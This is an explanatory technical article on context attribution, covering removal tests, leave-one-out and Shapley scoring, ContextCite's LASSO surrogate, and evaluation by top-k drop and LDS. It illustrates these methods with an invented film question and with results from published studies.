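# Tracing a language model's answers and summaries to the passages that caused them

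## What it means for a passage to cause an answer

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the text given to a language model led it to write a particular statement. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People often give one material to work from, such as search results, a contract or a news article. The model uses some of that material and ignores the rest, and its answer usually does not show which parts it used. An editor who wants to correct an error in a summary, or a lawyer deciding whether to rely on a statement in one, has to find the passage that led the model to write it.

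The *context* is all the text the model receives besides the question. A *source* is one unit of the context, usually a sentence or a passage. A *claim* is the part of the output that someone wants to trace, usually one sentence.

### Answering from retrieved text

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. In the system it describes, a retriever converts a question into a list of numbers and searches an index for the passages whose lists match it best. The index held Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A generator, which is a language model with 400 million parameters, then takes the question joined to a retrieved passage and writes the answer. An engineer can update the system's knowledge by swapping the index, whereas facts that a model absorbed into its weights during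 training are hard to revise or even inspect.

In that first design the generator handled each passage separately, and the system then combined the results. The systems that attribution researchers now study usually put all the passages into one prompt, one after another, together with the question. A user can open the retrieved passages and read them, but Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, note that this gives no direct view of which part influenced the answer. The model may not have needed any of them. On questions for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer, Lewis and colleagues found that their system still answered 11.8% correctly, working from partial clues or from what the generator had learned in training. (The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.)

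Summarisation needs no retriever, because the context is a single document and the request is to shorten it. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, use the word *abstractive* for summaries that paraphrase a document, possibly in words that appear nowhere in it. Language models generally write abstractive summaries, so searching the document for the wording of a summary sentence can fail to find where the sentence came from.

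### The probability of a claim

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the context, the question and the tokens already written. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole claim is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

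P(claim) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

Each token's probability also depends on the context and the question. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.36. Anyone who can run the model and read its token probabilities can compute this for an existing answer without generating new text. They can therefore change the context, keep the answer fixed, and measure how its probability changes.

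A claim often comes partway through a response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) computes the claim's probability given the response up to that point, so earlier sentences count as part of the input.

A passage may influence only a few tokens of an answer. Lewis and colleagues examined how their system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway from several retrieved documents. One document dominated as the system began the title *A Farewell to Arms*, and another as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the preference for any one document faded, apparently because the generator could finish the titles without the documents. The product of all the token probabilities still reflects such an influence, because one improbable token makes the whole claim improbable.

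Products of many probabilities become tiny. Thirty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.001, and three hundred give about 10⁻²⁹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token answer above, the natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, which add up to −1.02. Differences in log-probability also measure proportional change. A claim whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 loses 0.69 in log-probability, and so does one that falls from 0.002 to 0.001, because both have become half as likely. Subtracting the probabilities themselves would make the first change look 400 times larger.

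Some methods use log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), instead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found log-odds a more natural quantity for a regression to predict because they are unbounded, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. When the probability is small, as it is for most full sentences, log-odds are nearly equal to log-probability.

### An invented example

*Harbour Light* is an invented film, and the facts about it are invented too. Suppose a user asks, "In which country was the director of *Harbour Light* born?" The retriever returns three passages:

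- P1: Anna Berg directed *Harbour Light*.
- P2: Anna Berg was born in Norway.
- P3: The crew shot *Harbour Light* in Iceland.

The model answers "Norway".

Most readers would credit P1 and P2 because together they establish the answer, but the model could have produced the same answer in different ways. It may have used P1 to identify Anna Berg and P2 to find her birthplace. It may instead have copied the only country that the context connects with a birth, in which case P1 had no effect. If the film were real, the model might have learned the director's birthplace in training and used none of the passages.

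### Contributive and corroborative attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives separate names to two things that different research communities had both called "attribution". *Corroborative attribution* identifies sources that support a claim, whether or not the model used them, while *contributive attribution* identifies the sources that caused the model to produce the claim.

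Formally, a corroborative evaluator is a function that takes a claim and a source and returns 1 if the source corroborates the claim and 0 otherwise. A strict evaluator might require the source to contain the claim word for word. A looser one might accept a paraphrase, or require only that the claim follow if the source is true (entailment). The result doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it. A contributive evaluator returns a number between 0 and 1 for how important the source was to one particular model. Two models can therefore give the same answer from the same passages and have different contributive attributions.

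For *Harbour Light*, a reader can answer the corroborative question just by reading the passages. P1 and P2 together entail that the film's director was born in Norway, though neither does alone, and P3 adds no support. Answering the contributive question requires experiments on the model.

Corroborative and contributive attribution give different results when a model misreads a passage. Nallapati and colleagues give a real example from an early neural summariser. The news text reported that a substance in broccoli and its sprouts destroys the microbe behind most stomach cancers, but the system's summary was "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria". A corroborative search would find no support for this in the text. Nobody ran a removal test on the example, but there is little doubt that the summary came from the text's opening sentence, which contains four of its five words. Cohen-Wang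 and colleagues argue for contributive attribution because it would return the fact that the model misread, which a person could then use to correct the output. Similarly, if the model in the film example had answered "Iceland", P3 would be the likely cause, although it doesn't mention where anyone was born.

A passage can also support an answer without contributing to it. A model may state something it learned in training without using a passage in the context that contains the same information. It may also cite a passage that played no part in producing the claim, which is called a post-rationalised citation.

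### Testing for cause by removal

Worledge and colleagues wrote their contributive definition for training data. It compares the model with another one trained without the source, and retraining a large model for every source is impractical. In an appendix they suggest a different comparison for text in the prompt, which is to ask what the model would have written if the source had been absent. That requires no retraining. A researcher deletes the passage, runs the model again with the same question, and checks whether the claim has become less likely. Liu and colleagues write the result as a difference of log-probabilities:

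effect of source s = log P(claim | question, context) − log P(claim | question, context without s)

A large positive value means that the claim depended on the source, a value near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the claim without it, and a negative value means that the source made the claim less likely. For *Harbour Light*, the test deletes the three passages one at a time and keeps the answer "Norway" fixed. The minimum effect for counting a source as a cause is a convention. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a source relevant if removing it changed the claim's probability by at least a factor of two.

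They also point out that these attributions can be easier to validate than citations that a model writes for itself. If a passage led to a response, removing it should change the response substantially, and anyone with access to the model can check whether it does. Two years later, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) still frames the problem as estimating how the model's behaviour would have differed with parts of the context removed.

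The log-probability of an answer depends on its wording as well as its content. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the Moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". Suppose that without a certain source the model would have written "3,475,000 meters". Removing the source makes the original wording less likely but leaves the information unchanged, so by a test of content the source did not contribute. If the model would instead have written "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute, because without it the answer lacks the exact figure.

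*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts external information as influential if the model gives the answer that the information supports when it is present, but rarely gives that answer when it is absent. This standard is stricter than requiring a fall in the answer's probability. If deleting a passage lowers an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, a noticeable drop of 0.41 in log-probability, the model still gives that answer more often than not, so the passage fails the test.

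Removal scores are also ambiguous in a way that changing the scale can't fix. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) distinguish whether a passage's text contributes from whether the knowledge in it does. Removal tests only the text, so a supporting passage can score near zero when the model already has the fact in its weights. They treat this as a failure of attribution. But the low score is correct as a measure of influence, since deleting the passage changed almost nothing. It is misleading only if read as meaning that the passage is irrelevant.

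### From quotations to causes

Researchers came to this problem through work on models that cite sources. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through a text browser and answer from the sources it collected. Google's LaMDA, described in a paper in early 2022, backed its answers with web addresses. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) then presented GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that gave a verbatim quotation with its answer. GopherCite wrote the answer before the quotation, and its developers said they did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the claim. In 2023, Worledge and colleagues supplied terms for the difference between supporting an answer and causing it, chiefly with training data in mind. In September 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues defined context attribution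 as a separate problem and released ContextCite, a method that scores sources by removing random subsets of them. Liu and colleagues, writing two months later, credit Cohen-Wang and colleagues with coining the term "context attribution".

### HotpotQA and CNN/DailyMail

Many of the measurements in this field come from two datasets. One of them, HotpotQA, contains about 113,000 questions, most of them *multi-hop*, meaning that the answer requires facts from two or more passages. To build it, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that need both. One of their examples is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader must first work out that the person is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. Yang and colleagues call Thom Yorke the *bridge entity*, and Anna Berg has the same role in the *Harbour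 Light* question.

In the version of HotpotQA with distractors, the two relevant paragraphs are shuffled among eight others that a keyword search on the question picked out, which look relevant but do not help to answer it. The full context averages 42 sentences in the sample that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used. Crowd workers marked the sentences that determine the answer. These marks are corroborative labels, because they record what a person needed, and a model may have needed less. Some questions do not require both paragraphs. When Yang and colleagues checked examples from the development set by hand, they judged 92% to be multi-hop.

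CNN/DailyMail consists of news articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites, each accompanied by human-written bullet points. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) introduced the collection as a reading test, turning the bullet points into fill-in-the-blank questions with one name hidden. Nallapati and colleagues restored the bullets to their original order and treated them as a summary. Training articles average 766 words, and their summaries average 53 words, or just under four sentences.

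Attribution uses the summary the model writes, not the human-written one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked the model to summarize articles averaging 32 sentences in up to three sentences. A single summary sentence may condense several sentences of the article, and the dataset doesn't label which ones.

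## Preparing the attribution: claims, sources and how to remove a source

### Splitting the output into claims

The sentences of a summary usually draw on different parts of the article. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore split each response into sentences with standard software and attribute every sentence separately. A claim can also be any unbroken run of tokens, such as a phrase that a reader highlights. If it runs from token i to token j of the response, its probability is

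P(claim) = P(tokens i to j | context, question, tokens 1 to i−1)

The earlier tokens stay fixed when a source is removed, so a claim that follows from an earlier one can appear to have no source.

Scoring a whole response at once can hide a source's influence, because the source's effect on the log-probability of the response is the sum of its effects on the claims, and these can partly cancel. Suppose removing a source lowers the log-probability of the first claim by 2.0 and raises that of the second by 1.5. The log-probability of the whole response falls by only 0.5, although the source had a large effect on both claims. Scoring each claim separately takes little extra compute, because one run on the context without the source gives the probability of every token in the response.

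Software that splits a response only at full stops can join an introductory line to the first claim. For example, Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, opens one response with "Here is a summary of the article:" and begins the summary on a new line. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this error by splitting text at line breaks first and then into sentences.

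### Passages, sentences or words

Smaller sources locate an influence more precisely, but there are more of them to test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a sample of Wikipedia articles from TyDi QA, another question-answering dataset. These articles average 166 sentences, about four times as many as a HotpotQA context, and the longest has 872. Removing sources one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each source.

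They mostly used sentences as sources, but also tried single words on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. For an answer that listed a kicker's field goals, the top-scoring word was the "26" in a sentence about a 26-yard field goal, a number that a sentence-level score could not have singled out.

The word-level scores matched or beat those of the other methods tested, but they predicted the effects of ablations less well than sentence-level scores had in other experiments. ContextCite fits a linear model, which assumes that the effect of removing several sources is the sum of their separate effects. Words may fit this assumption poorly because they depend on one another more than sentences do. If "26" has already been removed, also removing "yard" probably changes little. A claim may also depend on many words, in which case the method needs more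 ablations to estimate their effects.

The list of sources should not include the question. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, give an example that scores the system instruction, three context passages and the question by removal. The question received 0.92 of the total, one passage received 0.08 and the rest received nothing. Without the question, the model is unlikely to give the answer, whatever the passages contain. Their experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but the same problem should arise with any model.

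### Deleting, replacing or masking

Deletion is the simplest way to remove a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues join the remaining sentences and give the model the shortened text. They warn that this can change the meaning of what remains. Their example is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie, but deleting the second sentence makes it refer to John.

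Suppose a user asks whether John visits San Francisco, and the model replies that the text doesn't include this information. Deleting the sentence about Charlie changes the meaning of the remaining text to say that John does visit, which makes the original reply much less likely. The deleted sentence therefore gets a high score, even though it mentions neither John nor San Francisco. The score correctly measures the effect of the deletion, but the deletion added a false statement to the context as well as removing a true one. Using whole passages as sources reduces this risk, because a pronoun and the name it refers to are usually in the same passage.

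HotpotQA raises a similar difficulty because the prompt includes each paragraph's title. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the title only when an ablation removes every sentence in the paragraph. Titles carry information, often the name of the person or film in question. If a paragraph has several sentences, removing any one of them leaves the title in place, so no sentence gets credit for what the title contributes.

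A placeholder keeps the text at its original length, but the placeholder itself can disturb the model. *OmniTrace* (2026), a study of models that accept text, images, audio and video, compares two kinds. One uses blank tokens, and the other gives every token in the source the same average embedding, where an embedding is the list of numbers into which a model converts a token. Hiding a random text passage with average embeddings lowered log-probability by 1.70 per output token, whichever passage was hidden, which made each token about 5.5 times less likely. Blank tokens lowered it by 0.03. The larger drop reflects damage from the replacement, since a random passage should rarely matter that much. For audio and video, the two kinds gave similar results. Hiding random passages is an easy way to check any removal method.

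*Masking* removes a source's influence while leaving its tokens in the input. Language models pass information between tokens through *attention*, in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. Every layer of the network has several attention heads, each with its own weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues block attention to the source's tokens in all layers and heads, so no information flows from them.

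Masking does not solve the pronoun problem, because information from "Charlie" can no longer reach "He", which leaves John as the only candidate. Blocking attention only while the model writes its answer might not fully remove the source, because the model's internal representation of "He" may already contain information from the sentence about Charlie.

### What the model's interface allows

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can use any of these methods. Masking requires control of the model's internals, while deletion requires only the probability of the original answer given the shortened context. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports experiments run through commercial interfaces that returned only token log-probabilities. The paper states that ContextCite needs the model's full probability distributions, but ContextCite's formula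 uses only the probability of the response.

An interface may return log-probabilities only for the text the model generates, when attribution needs those of the original claim. OpenAI provides them with the model's generated messages. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced a similar feature for Google's Gemini models, which covers each chosen token and its top alternatives. Suppose we remove P2 from the *Harbour Light* context and the model writes "Iceland". The interface then reports the probability of "Iceland", and that of "Norway" only if it is among the alternatives. This can be enough for a one-word answer. With a full sentence, the new answer soon departs from the old one, and the later probabilities no longer apply to the original claim.

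Several current models return no log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must stop requesting them unless they switch the model's reasoning off, which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

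A user who can see only the model's text, and not its log-probabilities, can still delete a passage, run the model again and compare the answers. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* compares them with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The lower the similarity after the highest-scoring passages are removed, the better the attribution. BERTScore changes little when an answer is only reworded, whereas the log-probability of the original wording can fall. But most measures rate two sentences as similar even if one says "Norway" where the other says "Iceland", so for factual answers it is safer to compare the fact itself.

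Answers also vary between runs with the same context. Developers used to reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, but OpenAI tells them to omit it when reasoning is on, and Anthropic's interface rejects values below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models. A text-only test therefore needs repeated runs. If a model answers "Norway" 90% of the time, twenty runs estimate that share with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If removing a source lowered the share to 80%, the drop would be hard to detect from the answers, but token probabilities would show it directly.

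### Compressed and rewritten passages

Some systems shorten the retrieved passages before the language model reads them. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) measures how this affects citations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, answered 944 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with five retrieved passages each, and cited the numbered texts it had received. A second model judged whether each cited text entailed the sentence that cited it. Mody calculated precision, the share of citations that pass this test, once against the compressed text and once against the original sentences it came from.

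| What the model read | Share of original length | Precision against the text it read | Precision against the original sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Selected whole sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Passages with individual tokens deleted (LLMLingua-2) | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| A written summary (RECOMP) | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

In one case, the model wrote that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a document that gives the same number, but the document was the compressor's summary and had no link to any retrieved passage. Mody uses the term *attribution laundering* for treating agreement with such a text as support from the original sources.

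The figure of 0.12 may understate the share of citations that the originals supported. The summaries carried no record of their sources, so Mody had to search for them. For each piece of summary, the search took the ten original sentences with the most similar wording and tested whether any one of them entailed it on its own. It found a match for 41% of the pieces. A summary sentence that combines facts from two originals would fail this test even if it were accurate. The gap persisted with a different judging model on 100 of the questions (0.78 against 0.13), but no human checked the judgements.

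LLMLingua-2 scored low partly because Mody's set-up did not record which source each remaining token came from, even though the method keeps those tokens verbatim. Selecting whole sentences preserves the link to the source, but it lowered the answers' match with the expected short answers from 0.34 to 0.26.

Mody tested support rather than causal use, but rewriting retrieved passages into a summary creates a similar gap for contributive attribution. Deleting sentences from the summary shows which of them influenced the answer. To trace the answer to a retrieved passage, a researcher has to remove that passage and rerun the compressor, then the model. The result reflects the combined behavior of the compressor and the model, and the compressor may also word the remaining material differently.

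### Measuring the scores: top-k drop and LDS

Two measures show how well a set of scores predicts the effects of removal. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the claim's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sources go together:

top-k drop = log P(claim | question, context) − log P(claim | question, context without the top k sources)

A larger drop means that the method found more influential sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report it for k = 1, 3 and 5.

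The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests all the scores at once. A researcher makes several random ablations and records the claim's probability under each. The predicted value for an ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists:

LDS = ρ(actual probabilities, predicted values)

With n ablations and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)), where d is the difference between an ablation's ranks in the two lists. A value of 1 means the scores put the ablations in exactly the right order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

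Suppose "Norway" has a probability of 0.90 with all three *Harbour Light* passages in place. Method A scores P1 at 0.4, P2 at 2.9 and P3 at 0.2, while method B scores P1 at 2.0, P2 at 0.5 and P3 at 1.5. All these numbers are invented.

| Passages kept | Actual probability of "Norway" | Predicted by A | Predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | 0.92 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| P2 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| P2, P3 | 0.60 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
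| P1, P3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| P3 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Method A ranks P2 first. Removing P2 leaves P1 and P3, so A's top-1 drop is log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. Method B ranks P1 first, and removing P1 gives a top-1 drop of log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. For k = 2, removing P2 and P1 raises A's drop to 3.40, while removing P1 and P3 reduces B's drop to 0.25, because P3 had been making "Norway" less likely.

Method A's predictions rank the ablations correctly except for one swap, between "P2" and "P2, P3", so Σd² is 2 and the LDS is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For method B, Σd² is 20 and the LDS is 0. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would change neither measure, because top-k drop depends only on which sources come first and LDS only on the order of the predictions. Both measures usually remove sources in the same way as the method under test, so neither would reveal a side effect such as the changed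 pronoun.

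## Scoring sources by removing them

Removing a sentence can change an answer greatly or not at all, depending on what else the context contains. Scoring methods differ mainly in which other sources they leave in place and how they combine the results. Let D be the full set of d sources, and let g(S) be the log-odds of the original claim when the context contains only the sources in a subset S of D.

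### Leave-one-out

The simplest method applies the removal test to each source in turn and keeps all the others:

leave-one-out score of source i = g(D) − g(D without i)

Researchers also compute this score from log-probabilities. Leave-one-out tests every sentence directly, so no other method can do better at finding the one whose removal lowers the claim's probability most. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for this top-1 drop.

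Each of these tests removes one source and leaves the others in place, so the scores don't show what happens when two sources are removed together. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analysed 26 methods that explain a model's output by removing parts of its input. They warn that removing inputs one at a time can give near-zero scores to all the inputs in a related group, even though the group as a whole matters. This can happen when two sentences in a news article state the same fact.

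### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. To apply it to text, start with an empty context and add the sources one at a time, noting how much each one raises the claim's log-odds when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average rise over every possible order:

Shapley value of source i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [g(S with i) − g(S)]

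The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the sources in S, and no others, come before i. With three passages, it is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two passages that could precede i when i comes second, and 1/3 when i comes last.

Covert and colleagues list the properties that make this average attractive:

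- The scores add up to g(D) − g(∅), the total effect of the context.
- Two sources that always have the same effect get the same score.
- A source that never has an effect gets zero.
- If one quantity is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

No other way of dividing the total has all four properties. Leave-one-out lacks only the first. The last property is useful for long answers because, on the log-probability scale, a source's score for a paragraph is the sum of its scores for the paragraph's sentences.

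Shapley values have all four properties for any function g, even when documents interact. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write that retrieved documents generally do not satisfy these conditions, because the documents interact and their effects do not add up. This misreads the last property, which concerns adding two quantities, not the effects of two documents. If documents interact, the scores fail to predict g for a smaller set of documents.

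The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation needs the claim's probability for every subset of the sources, and d sources have 2ᵈ subsets. This is practical for small sets such as the six retrieved documents in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which have 64 subsets. Nematov and colleagues used ten documents per question, or 1,024 subsets, for 100 questions from each of two datasets. They used the exact values as a reference for estimates made from only 32, 64 or 100 subsets.

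For longer contexts, *TracLLM* (2025) describes how to estimate the values by sampling. The method shuffles the sources, adds them one by one, and averages each source's effect over the shuffles. Each shuffle still takes about one run per source, so ten shuffles of a 32-sentence article take about 320 runs.

### ContextCite's algorithm

If a simple formula could predict the claim's log-odds for any ablation, its coefficients would show how much each source matters. A formula fitted for this purpose is a *surrogate model*. ContextCite uses a linear one:

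predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if the context includes source i and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of source i, and b is the prediction for an empty context. The method has five steps:

1. Split the context into d sources and choose the claim.
2. Make n random ablations. For each one, flip a fair coin for every source and keep the source only if the coin shows heads.
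3. Run the language model on each shortened context and compute p, the probability of the original claim.
4. Convert each p to log-odds, y = log(p/(1−p)).
5. Fit the linear model to the n results with LASSO, and use the weights w₁ to w_d as the scores.

LASSO is a form of linear regression that charges a price for every weight that is not zero. It chooses b and the weights to minimise

(1/2n) Σ (y − predicted y)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

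The first sum runs over the ablations and the second over the sources. Ordinary least squares minimises only the first sum. With 98 sentences and 32 ablations, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the results perfectly, and most would be useless for predicting the results of new ablations. The penalty favours solutions in which most weights are exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set λ to 0.01.

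Scoring that favors a small number of sources suits a model that uses only a few for each claim. One experiment removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed a claim's probability by at least a factor of two. For 95% of the claims that Llama-3-8B wrote in news summaries, the count was 11 or fewer, in articles averaging 32 sentences. The corresponding count on Natural Questions was 6 or fewer, in Wikipedia articles averaging 103 sentences. Removing one sentence at a time misses sentences that repeat one another, so some claims may depend on more sentences than these counts suggest.

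In one ContextCite example, a user asks Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica in January, with a 98-sentence article as context. The reply gives temperatures for McMurdo Station and the Antarctic Peninsula. Using 32 ablations, ContextCite gave weights of 58.1 and 33.9 to the two sentences that contain these facts, and 3.06 to the next sentence, about precipitation. The weights are large because the claim being traced was the whole reply, and removing a source made many of the reply's tokens less likely.

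The linear model fits this example well, since the effect of removing both sentences was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This is probably because each sentence supplies a different part of the reply, and the log-probabilities of the parts add up.

ContextCite closely follows LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers' outputs. Both fit a sparse linear model to ablated inputs. LIME gives the most weight to ablations that change the input little, so its scores describe the model's behaviour near the original input. ContextCite weights all ablations equally, and its score for a sentence estimates the average effect of including that sentence when about half of the others are missing. This can differ from the effect of deleting the sentence from the full article.

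### Why a few dozen ablations can be enough

Fitting a linear model with d weights normally requires at least d observations. If only k of the sources matter, it can require far fewer, because the task is then mostly to identify those k.

Suppose that a single sentence determines the claim, so that the claim is likely when the context includes the sentence and unlikely when it does not. An irrelevant sentence can be mistaken for the influential one only if, in every ablation, it happens to be included when the claim is likely and removed when the claim is unlikely. Because a coin flip decides whether each sentence is included, the chance of this halves with each ablation and is 1 in 1,024 after ten. A 98-sentence article would then have about 0.1 accidental matches on average. An article of 872 sentences, about nine times as many, needs only three more ablations to reach the same average,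 because the number of ablations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sentences.

When k sentences matter, their effects obscure one another, so the number of ablations needed also grows roughly in proportion to k. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a known result that puts this number on the order of k log d, where d is the total number of sentences. The result relies on an independent coin flip to decide whether each sentence is removed. If two sentences were always removed together, no number of ablations could separate their effects.

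*Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* provides the constant that an order of magnitude leaves out, for observations that follow a normal distribution. LASSO identifies exactly the right variables once the number of observations exceeds about 2k log(d − k) + k, and below that it fails. Coin flips do not follow a normal distribution, but they belong to a broader class of random designs that, according to *Thresholded Lasso for high dimensional variable selection and statistical estimation* (2010), meets the condition LASSO needs with a similar number of observations.

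The formula describes large problems, so it is only a rough guide for contexts of ordinary length. It gives about 20 ablations for 2 influential sentences out of 98, as in the Antarctica example, about 30 for 3 out of 98, and about 61 for 6 out of 103. A summary sentence that depends on 11 of an article's 32 sentences would need about 78, more than twice the number of sentences in the article. Thirty-two ablations should therefore be enough for a claim that depends on two or three sentences, but too few to identify every source of a claim that condenses a third of an article.

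### Two passages that work only together

Suppose the model can answer the *Harbour Light* question only by combining P1, which names the director, with P2, which gives her birthplace. "Norway" has a probability of 0.90 when the context contains both passages and 0.10 otherwise. In log-odds, these probabilities are 2.20 and −2.20, a gap of 4.39. P3 has no effect, so we can leave it out.

Removing either P1 or P2 from the full context lowers the log-odds by 4.39, so leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 4.39. The two scores add up to 8.79, twice the effect of removing both passages.

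The Shapley values average what each passage adds over the two possible orders of P1 and P2. In either order, the first passage adds nothing and the second adds 4.39. Each passage therefore gets a value of 2.20, and together they account for the whole gap.

A linear model fitted to the four possible contexts without a penalty also gives each passage a weight of 2.20, with b = −3.30:

| Passages kept | Probability of "Norway" | Log-odds | Linear fit | Error (actual − fit) |
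|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| P1 only | 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| P2 only | 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 | −3.30 | 1.10 |

The fit is off by about 1.10 for every context. Its predicted probabilities are 0.75 with both passages, 0.25 with only one and 0.04 with neither. The error arises because a linear model gives P1 the same effect whether or not P2 is present, while in this example P1 has an effect of 4.39 with P2 and none without it. The weight of 2.20 is the average of these two effects. More ablations would not reduce the error. The LASSO penalty does not cause it either, since at λ = 0.01 the penalty only reduces the weights from 2.20 to 2.16. Adding a term for the combination, 4.39 × v₁v₂, would remove the error.

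The weights alone do not reveal the problem. In another model, each passage might help separately, so that "Norway" has a probability of 0.90 with both passages, 0.50 with either one and 0.10 with neither. The log-odds are then 2.20, 0 and −2.20, and the linear model fits them perfectly, again with weights of 2.20. Deleting P2 would reduce the answer's probability to 0.50 in the second model and to 0.10 in the first, but the ContextCite scores would be almost the same.

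The same doubt applies to one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' HotpotQA examples. Llama-3-8B had to name an artist who has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it answered Steven Wilson. The four highest scores, between 1.46 and 1.82, went to sentences about the album, its release date, Wilson himself and his collaborations. A reader needs several of these facts together to reach the answer, but a model that drew on each sentence separately could also produce such similar scores.

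Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether the linear model is adequate by holding back a few ablations and comparing its predictions with the actual results, for instance by LDS. Over the four contexts in the table, LDS is high, at 0.82, because the fit correctly ranks the context with both passages first, so the size of the errors is more revealing here. Comparing the weights with leave-one-out scores also helps, because a leave-one-out score well above the fitted weight is a sign that a source depends on others. Both methods give 2.20 when each passage helps separately, but leave-one-out gives 4.39 when the passages work only together.

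### Kernel SHAP and the choice of ablations

The Shapley values and the linear fit agree on 2.20 because there are only two passages. Covert and colleagues show that leave-one-out scores and Shapley values both come from the same kind of linear regression, and differ only in how much each ablation counts:

| Weight of an ablation that keeps the subset S | Scores produced by the regression |
|---|---|
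| 1 if at most one source is missing, otherwise 0 | Leave-one-out scores |
| 1 for every subset | Banzhaf values |
| (d−1) / [C(d,\|S\|) × \|S\| × (d−\|S\|)] | Shapley values |

C(d,|S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. A source's Banzhaf value is its average effect over all subsets of the other sources, counting every subset equally. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) also proves that a linear regression that weights all subsets equally produces these values. ContextCite's coin flips make every subset equally likely, so with enough ablations and no penalty, its weights would approach the Banzhaf values.

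Shapley and Banzhaf values differ when an answer needs more than two passages together. If it needs three and the gap is still 4.39, each passage has a Shapley value of 1.46 but a Banzhaf value of 1.10. If it needs five, the values are 0.88 and 0.27. The Banzhaf value falls quickly because a random ablation keeps all five passages only once in 32 times. If ContextCite used 32 ablations, there would be a 36% chance that none of them kept all five. The claim's log-odds would then be the same in every run, and all five passages would score zero.

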